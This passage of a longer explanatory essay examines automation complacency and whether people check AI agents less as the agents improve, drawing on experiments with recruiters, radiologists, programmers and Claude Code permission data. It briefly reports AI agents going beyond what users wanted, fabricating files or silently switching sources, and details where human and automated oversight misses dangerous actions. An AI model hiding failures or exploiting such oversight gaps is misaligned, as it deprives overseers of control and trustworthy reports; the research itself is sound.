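Better automation can make the whole system less safe if people's checking gets worse faster than the machine gets better. But checking can't get worse than no checking at all, so a machine that fails rarely enough will have fewer uncaught failures with nobody watching than its predecessor had with a careful supervisor. People may then use it more, or for more dangerous work, which can increase the harm again.

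The best-known experiment on this question, which studied recruiters, gives only weak evidence that a better machine led to worse decisions. Airliners have become far safer as they have become more automated, though automation is only one of the reasons.

### How many failures get through

A failure gets through if the machine makes it and the person does not catch it:

rate of uncaught failures = failure rate × miss probability

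Suppose a machine fills prescriptions and a pharmacist checks each one. The pharmacy then upgrades the machine twice.

| Machine | Its errors per 1,000 prescriptions | Share the pharmacist misses | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 (1 in 20) | 20% | 10 (1 in 100) |
| First upgrade | 20 (1 in 50) | 80% | 16 (1.6 in 100) |
| Second upgrade | 5 (1 in 200) | 100% | 5 (0.5 in 100) |

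After the first upgrade, the machine makes less than half as many errors, but the pharmacist misses a share of them four times as large, so more wrong prescriptions reach patients. After the second upgrade, the pharmacist has stopped checking, but patients are still safer than with the original machine.

If a new machine's failure rate is below the old rate of uncaught failures, fewer failures will go uncaught even if people stop checking its work. For this pharmacy the threshold is 1 in 100. A more reliable machine could let more errors through only if its failure rate were between 1 in 100 and the original's 1 in 20.

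That range is wider when people were already checking well. If the pharmacist had missed only 1 error in 100, the original system would have let through 1 wrong prescription in 2,000. The machine would then have to become 100 times as reliable to match that rate without the pharmacist's checks.

If people already check a system's output badly, less safety is lost when they become complacent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering a set of low-confidence questions adopted an AI model's suggestion 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If a better model made 40 per cent fewer errors, people would adopt fewer wrong suggestions even if they accepted every one. Even when people rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 29 per cent of the time.

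In the 1993 flight simulation, more reliable automation made the system safer in one comparison and less safe in another. At the constant low setting, both the automation and the person missed roughly 4.7 malfunctions every ten minutes, compared with 1.3 at the constant high setting. The high setting would have been safer even if its users had caught nothing, since the automation missed only two. But when the automation alternated between the settings, only about 0.8 malfunctions went undetected, although this automation was less reliable on average than the constant high setting. An employer could not get the same benefit by buying a less reliable machine, because the change in reliability seems to have kept people alert.

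The miss probability can also rise even when people check as carefully as ever. Suppose 40 of the original machine's 50 errors are wrong drugs, which the pharmacist always spots, and ten are slightly wrong doses, which the pharmacist never spots. An upgrade that eliminates the wrong drugs raises the miss probability from 20 to 100 per cent, but ten errors still reach patients, so the upgrade saves the pharmacist some work without making anyone safer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the related point that a system of a person and an AI fails only when both miss the same hazard, so even a modestly accurate AI can help a lot if its errors differ from the person's.

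### More use and worse failures

Total harm also depends on how much people use the machine and how bad each failure is:

total harm = number of actions × failure rate × miss probability × harm per failure

Heavier or riskier use can outweigh a lower failure rate. Suppose the second upgrade is so convenient that the pharmacy goes from 1,000 prescriptions a day to 5,000. Then 25 wrong prescriptions reach patients each day, compared with ten from the original machine. If the pharmacy also starts using the machine for chemotherapy drugs, each error may do far more harm.

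Failures can increase in one place even as the total falls. If other pharmacies used to fill the extra 4,000 prescriptions by hand and got 1 in 100 wrong, patients received 50 wrong prescriptions a day before the change and 25 after.

Harm per failure may also depend on how closely people are watching. The formula treats each failure as either caught or missed, but one caught late can do more damage than one caught at once. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, could easily have corrected the ship's drift in the first hour.

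### Why checking might fall faster than failures

The formula does not specify how much less people will check a better machine. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model in which a person who sensibly weighs effort against accuracy can make more mistakes with a better machine.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire an applicant, who is either suitable or unsuitable. A machine gives the applicant a score, s, between 0 and 1. The machine's precision, a, determines how well the score separates suitable from unsuitable applicants. The probability density of a score is a × s^(a−1) for suitable applicants and a × (1−s)^(a−1) for unsuitable ones. When a is 1, all scores are equally likely for both, so the machine is useless. As a grows, the scores approach perfect accuracy.

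The recruiter can follow the score or investigate. A correct decision has a payoff of 1, and investigating always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff. If the reduction is 0.2, the recruiter investigates only when following the score has more than a 20 per cent chance of being a mistake.

Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. The odds that an applicant with score s is suitable are then (s/(1−s))^(a−1). The recruiter hires without investigating when these odds are above 4 to 1, and rejects without investigating when they are below 1 to 4. Mistakes happen only when an applicant's score is misleading enough to cross one of these lines. For a above 1, the chance of this is:

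combined error = (1 + 4^(1/(a−1)))^(−a)

| Precision (a) | Error rate of the machine alone | Share of its errors the recruiter misses | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 35.4% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 39% | 1.2% |

The combined error is near zero when a is just above 1, because the recruiter investigates almost everyone. It peaks at about 4.4 per cent when a is near 2.3, then falls. As a rises from 1.5 to 2, the machine's error rate drops by less than a third, but the share of its errors that the recruiter misses quadruples.

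The recruiter is still better off with each improvement, because the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost. The invoice worker made the same kind of choice when deciding to stop checking. Such a choice becomes a safety problem if the mistakes harm other people.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that investigating an applicant always gives the right answer. This makes a useless machine look ideal, because the recruiter investigates everyone and is never wrong. Dell'Acqua adopted the assumption to keep the mathematics simple and argued that the basic tension would survive without it. But without it the effect can become very small. Suppose investigating gives the right answer only 90 per cent of the time and costs 0.1, so the recruiter investigates the same applicants as before. The combined error is 10 per cent with a useless machine. As the machine improves, the error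 rises to only about 10.5 per cent, then falls to 6.3 per cent when a is 3 and 1.8 per cent when a is 5.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled a worker with limited time who sets up projects for an AI and then decides how long to spend reviewing and correcting each result. They proved that if the worker knows how good the AI is, a better AI never reduces the number of successful projects. But the number of failures can also rise.

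For example, suppose a worker has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. Each hour of review fixes 63 per cent of the remaining failures. With a useless AI, the worker does best by reviewing each project for about 1.15 hours, and finishes 47 projects, of which 32 succeed and 15 fail. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the worker does best by not reviewing at all, and 50 projects succeed while 50 fail. That is an improvement if a failed project merely earns nothing, as Qi and Wang assume, but it may not be if failures hurt people.

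Over-trust can also reduce the number of successes. If the worker believes the AI succeeds half the time but it succeeds only 21 per cent of the time, the worker will still skip the review and end up with about 21 successful projects, fewer than the 32 possible without AI. Qi and Wang proved that when people overestimate an AI enough, improving it can lower their output over some range.

Employers could pay people to keep checking, but this may become expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Suppose an employer can see only whether the final result is right, and pays the reviewer a bonus when it is. Checking always catches failures, but takes effort that the reviewer values at £1. If the machine fails 1 time in 20, checking raises the chance of a bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least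 £20 to make checking worthwhile. If the machine fails 1 time in 200, the bonus must be at least £200, and a reviewer who never checks will still collect it 199 times in 200. An employer might reasonably choose a less reliable AI, or keep the more reliable one, accept its occasional failures and do without a reviewer.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelancing website. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

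He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time. He told those with AI roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The main results cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
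|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The figures for recruiters with AI are estimates from Dell’Acqua's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between recruiters.

Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about 60 per cent longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Clicks, which measured how much of each application they opened, did not differ significantly (p = 0.29).

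The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI made correct decisions only one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did better by a wider margin on the ten-point score, which combines each decision with how confident the recruiter was in it. That difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). A recruiter can raise this score without making more correct decisions, by being less confident in the wrong ones.

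Later accounts have made the result sound stronger. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and says recruiters with the worse AI learned its weaknesses and improved to compensate. But their advantage over recruiters without AI barely changed, from 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored applications to 3.1 in the second. If they learned to work better with the AI, they had probably done so by the end of the practice round.

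Jason Collins made a more basic criticism in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The better AI was right 85 per cent of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74 per cent. He concluded that firms should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay more attention.

He also doubted that the accuracy result would hold up if the experiment were repeated, because the p-value was borderline and the difference between the AIs was small. Besides giving the two groups different accuracy percentages, Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording might have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins had more confidence in the results for time and effort.

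His main criticism shows that the formula for uncaught failures leaves out mistakes that people add. The better AI was wrong 15 per cent of the time, so recruiters who always followed it would have made 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions. The recruiters made about 26, so they must have replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one in at least 11 of every 100 decisions. Even recruiters with the perfect AI relied on it too little, rejecting about 15 per cent of its advice although they knew it was almost always right.

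*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person working with automation typically performs at a level between the person alone and the automation alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a human reviewer can therefore make a good machine's results worse, even if the reviewer is paying attention.

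The average does not apply everywhere. Without AI, the recruiters were less accurate than even the worse AI, so they had little to contribute. Dell'Acqua points out that real applicants may write their applications to get past an algorithm, and a recruiter might notice this when the algorithm does not. Someone who has information the machine lacks, or who steps in only when there is a clear sign of trouble, may catch errors without adding many of their own.

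### What aviation's safety record shows

Airliners have had automation for longer than most machines, and their accidents are unusually well documented. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations.

| Generation | In service from | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
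| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight computers and warnings of nearby terrain | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that help keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Each rate is a ten-year average. The first dates from about 1981, the second from the 2000s and the others from 2025. At the first generation's rate, the 35.2 million flights in 2025 would have had about 86 fatal accidents. Airbus counted three, but it left out the June crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

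Growth in traffic has not cancelled out the improvement. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2016–2025 with the previous ten years. Flights increased by 22 per cent, but the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that automation must make a system more dangerous. Any harm from pilots' complacency and lost skills was smaller than the combined benefit of everything that improved. But they cannot show how much of that benefit came from automation. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, all of which changed over the same decades. Newer aircraft also benefited from the lessons of earlier accidents.

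Comparing aircraft that flew in the same period removes some of these differences. Boeing's figures include two widely used families, the 737-600 to -900 and the original Airbus A320 family. Airbus puts the 737 in the third generation and the A320, with its electronic flight controls, in the fourth. Yet the 737s had 0.08 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, and the A320s had 0.07. If accidents without deaths are included, the rates are 0.16 and 0.17. Much of the gap between the third and fourth generations as a whole may therefore come from older models in the third. This comparison is also imperfect, because the A320 entered service earlier and different airlines fly the two families. Both families are also highly automated, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of automation in general.

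The effect on safety also depends on the kind of automation. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents in which a working aircraft flew into the ground, water or an obstacle fell by 87 per cent between the second and third generations of aircraft, and attributes this partly to terrain warnings. In Wiener and Curry's terms, a terrain warning monitors the pilot's flying. It gives the crew a second chance to notice a mistake without taking over the flying, so it need not reduce their practice. The fourth generation's limits on dangerous manoeuvres also act as a backstop while the pilot is flying. The record of such systems is weaker evidence about automation that takes over a task and leaves a person to watch it.

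Accident rates also cannot show whether pilots have become better or worse at catching failures. If an aircraft's systems failed a tenth as often and pilots missed three times the share of those failures, the number of missed failures would still fall by 70 per cent.

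## Do people who supervise AI show the same pattern?

People who supervise AI show much of the same pattern. They miss many of the AI's mistakes, especially when nothing visibly goes wrong, and experienced users more often let it act without asking first. But few studies have varied how reliable the AI is, so there is little direct evidence that people check a better AI less.

In the most useful studies, researchers plant errors and count how many the participants catch, which gives an estimate of how likely people are to miss one. Records of behaviour, such as how often users approve an AI's actions, come from real work but do not show how many failures users missed. Surveys and interviews are the weakest evidence, because people can be badly wrong about how well they check.

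### Programmers and silent defects

In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote code directly into their file. The researchers had chosen the agent's output beforehand. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic tests. In the remaining two, the code failed the tests, and a comment described the problem. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, and the researchers had warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

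Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In the 43 cases they got wrong, they were almost as confident that the code met every requirement as when they were right, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them (79 per cent).

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The researchers traced how far each participant's checking got:

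| How the checking ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants nearly always did some extra checking, so complacency, in the sense of not checking, explains few of these misses. Their checks often could not have revealed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, much as the Royal Majesty's officers took the ship's position from the receiver that had failed.

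More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. The groups are small, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs to know both the work and the machine.

In the most striking result, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this. That would be a very fast version of the habit Parasuraman and Manzey described, in which each success makes people a little less inclined to check.

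However, the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants fixed 39 per cent of silent defects when these came before the visible failure in a set of tasks. If one success had only cancelled the effect of the failure, detection should have returned to about that level instead of dropping to 9 per cent. Some tasks were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for task difficulty (p = 0.02), but it needs confirmation in a larger experiment.

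Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of these checks could reveal the defect, and participants interpreted the results better. One said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too. Participants' average confidence hardly changed.

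The experiment did not vary the agent's reliability. The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so it was less reliable than the low setting in the 1993 flight simulation. The results therefore show that people can miss most silent defects even when an agent fails often, but not what they would do with a better one. Participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the tasks had been more serious. The session was also brief compared with ordinary use. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

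### A defect that nobody planted

Silent defects also occur when no experimenter has planted them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe one from their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, in a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer was close enough to count as correct. The scientists found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

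Someone who checked only the answer would have accepted this work, but the same shortcut could have given a wrong result on another set of flies. The lead scientist described a similar risk in passing data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph.

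Checking an agent's method can take much longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh give an example from another study, in which a team of five agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. Few people would read all of that to check such an answer, and the time required would justify skipping it unless a great deal depended on the answer.

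Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because they make people complacent. Their fieldwork did not measure this. The scientists they observed were testing the agents, so they were looking for mistakes. Scientists who only wanted the result might have accepted the neat output file.

### Clinicians reading images

Clinicians follow wrong advice from AI too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

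| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures exaggerate the harm of using AI, though, because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Some of the correct ratings in the first column may have been due to the suggestions. A product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would also be unusually bad, and radiologists might respond differently to a better one.

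*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with X-ray images, avoided the first problem by recording each participant's own diagnosis before showing any AI feedback. Accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose about as much after correct feedback (13.0 points) but fell twice as much after incorrect feedback (9.6 points).

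Wrong advice did much less damage here than in the mammogram experiment. This may be because people find it easier to disagree with a machine once they have committed to an answer, although the images and questions also differed. If the gains and losses did not depend on the AI's accuracy, the feedback would improve the average result as long as the AI was right more than about 26 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent for students. But people who become used to a more accurate AI could lose more each time it is wrong.

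*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being warned that the AI was unreliable. Ignorance of the error rate cannot fully explain this, which makes a habit of following the advice more plausible. Some clinicians may also have found the images difficult and thought that even an unreliable AI might be more accurate than they were.

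Changing one's mind after seeing an AI's opinion is not always automation bias. In the study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons whenever they revised a mammogram reading. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. A second look at the image can catch an error, but extra confidence based on trust in the AI adds no new evidence about the image and may discourage a second look. These are the trainees' own explanations, and people do not always know why they changed their minds.

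### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

By default, Claude Code has asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. The company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

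A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfectly careful user rejects those five and approves 99.5 per cent, while someone who never reads the requests approves 100 per cent, so the approval rate barely distinguishes them. An increase from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent is making fewer objectionable requests.

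Anthropic reports that users reject 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the agent's plans for how to do a job. The higher rate shows that people are willing to disagree with the agent. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, whereas most single commands are routine, so we would expect a large difference even if users read everything carefully.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to use instead blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

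The testers also did worse as they answered more requests, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, much steeper than the one Mackworth found among people watching a pointer. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who read least, which could explain part of the fall.

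This is good evidence that people who approve one request after another can miss nearly all the dangerous ones, but the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review commands badly, because it published the result in an announcement that it was making the automated check the default for many users. In March, Anthropic had been more cautious, writing that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The check had missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

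According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had already switched off permission requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about operating system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Some of these users may have decided that the requests were not worth the interruption, rather than acting out of inattention. A user who would catch only one dangerous command in seven loses little protection by switching the requests off.

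### Do experienced users stop watching?

More experienced users of Claude Code let it do more on its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But over the same range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, from about 5 per cent of turns for new users to about 9 per cent for experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

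These figures could mean that users trust the agent more as it keeps succeeding and stop looking at what it does, as Bainbridge would have predicted. They could also mean that users have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because the agent stops anyway. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches the overall direction and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours the second explanation.

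The interruptions suggest that experienced users don't simply walk away, because someone who isn't watching will seldom interrupt. But people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because the user had already had enough help. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or give it missing information in about three turns out of 100. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction but did not get one.

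Other differences between the groups could explain the figures. Someone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. New users start with approval switched on, and some may not yet know how to change it.

Anthropic's own staff provide a rough comparison over time. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have been watching less closely, or they may have been watching just as closely and had less to correct because the agent succeeded more often. Both explanations predict fewer interventions, so these figures can't show which is right.

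Data from other companies' products that use Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). This seems backwards, since complex work offers more opportunities for mistakes. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come mainly from experienced users. An AI model estimated the complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes detected involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

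Programming may also be unusually well suited to a change of method. A programmer can let the agent finish, run the code and undo the result if it fails. A lawyer who lets an agent draft a contract has no equivalent test, and checking the draft may take much of the expertise needed to write it. Even for programmers, the method works only when failures are visible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* let the agent finish and then ran tests, but still missed most of the silent defects.

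### Deferring without noticing

Experts can leave decisions to an AI and still regard them as their own. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), report a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. They faced four analytical choices, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge.

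The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent if the agent had no influence. So at least 72 of every 100 choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the analysts explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

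The trial is strong evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, because the option it favoured was chosen at random, but it does not show that they missed errors, because neither option was wrong. An analyst may sensibly accept a well-argued suggestion when both options are reasonable. But an organisation that relies on the analyst for an independent opinion will often get the agent's instead, and asking the analyst would probably not reveal this.

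Surveys of how carefully people think when they use AI have the same weakness. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits the idea that trust leads people to check less. But the researchers did not test whether anyone had missed a mistake, and some of these people may have been right that the AI needed little supervision for the task.

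*Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, conducted before its experiment. One had checked the AI's work closely at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others had decided to check less because a task was unimportant or they were short of time. Some did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong. For example, one person became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviews suggest that the same person may check less on purpose in one task and without noticing in another.

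What people say about their own checking has some value. In the experiment with programmers, confidence hardly distinguished the defects people had fixed from those they had missed, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.14 out of 5 for silent defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because a person who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

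### When the AI's accuracy changes

Testing Bainbridge's claim directly requires giving people AI systems of different reliability and measuring how closely they check each one. The experiment with recruiters did this, and the effects were clearer on the time recruiters spent than on the accuracy of their decisions. There is little comparable evidence about AI agents.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) varied the accuracy of an AI that classed statements as truthful or deceptive with different degrees of confidence. The researchers measured how far people's own judgements differed from the AI's. When the AI was very confident that a statement was deceptive, people's judgements differed from the less accurate AI's by an average of 39.5 points and from the more accurate AI's by 26.4. People also stayed closer to the more accurate AI in six of the other nine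 combinations of verdict and confidence.

People therefore tended to follow the better system more, which is sensible. The experiment does not show whether they examined the evidence less carefully, and the paper's title describes people wrongly rejecting the AI's confident accusations, which is the opposite of automation bias. People may be more reluctant to call someone a liar based on an AI's judgment than to accept a piece of code.

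How well people distinguish an AI's right answers from its wrong ones matters as much as how often they follow it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people adopted 77 per cent of the AI's right suggestions and 61 per cent of its wrong ones. This difference of 16 percentage points means they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not much. They may do better where the AI's mistakes are more obvious.

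People may also judge an AI by what kind of mistakes it makes, not just how many. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought an AI less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks than when it made them on hard ones. People could therefore check one system more than another that is equally reliable. They might keep trusting a system that fails only on difficult work, even though that is where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

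## What keeps supervisors alert and able to intervene?

Supervisors seem to do best when they regularly have something to do, such as running the task by hand for a while, dealing with failures in training, or finding test cases planted among the real ones. Warning them that the machine can fail helps much less. Most of the experiments behind these remedies were small and short, and researchers have tried few of the remedies with AI agents.

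### Bainbridge's own remedies

People are bad at watching for rare events, so Bainbridge wanted alarms to do it for them, with further alarms to monitor the first ones if necessary. In a large plant, the alarms also have to guide the operator to the right place. But a serious fault can set off many alarms at once, and she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse the operator. The crew of Air France 447 may have been confused by too many alarms in this way.

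Bainbridge also wanted machines to fail obviously. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller may open the inlet valve further to keep the level steady, so the operator notices nothing until the valve is fully open and the level drops. She suggested that the automation should also monitor unusual changes of this kind. AI agents can hide failures too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents made up files, or used a different source when the one they needed was unavailable. One test is to ask an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file and see whether it reports that the file is missing.

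Bainbridge wanted machines to shut themselves down when stopping is simple and causes little loss, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and she thought nobody should build such a plant if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Many AI agents are easy cases, because pausing a program that is editing files usually causes little loss. Pausing an agent halfway through moving a company's data may cause much more.

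Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skill by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The drawback is losing whatever the machine would have done better in that time. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by four percentage points, as it did at the US veterans' hospitals, doctors who switched it off for one colonoscopy in five would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000.

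If operators could not control the process by hand, Bainbridge thought the company must provide practice on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Neither can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. But in Casner's study, pilots who had practised diagnosing odd faults in refresher courses were no better at it than pilots who hadn't.

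### Returning control at intervals

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of hands-on control improves later monitoring. Participants did three tasks at once in a flight simulation, over three half-hour sessions, while automation managed the engines. For the first 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the automation's failures. One group then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly did so. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures. A comparison set of participants never ran the engine task by hand.

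This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can improve monitoring, but the experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. People working by hand had to deal with every engine malfunction, not just the ones the automation missed, so they may have improved because they had practised spotting malfunctions.

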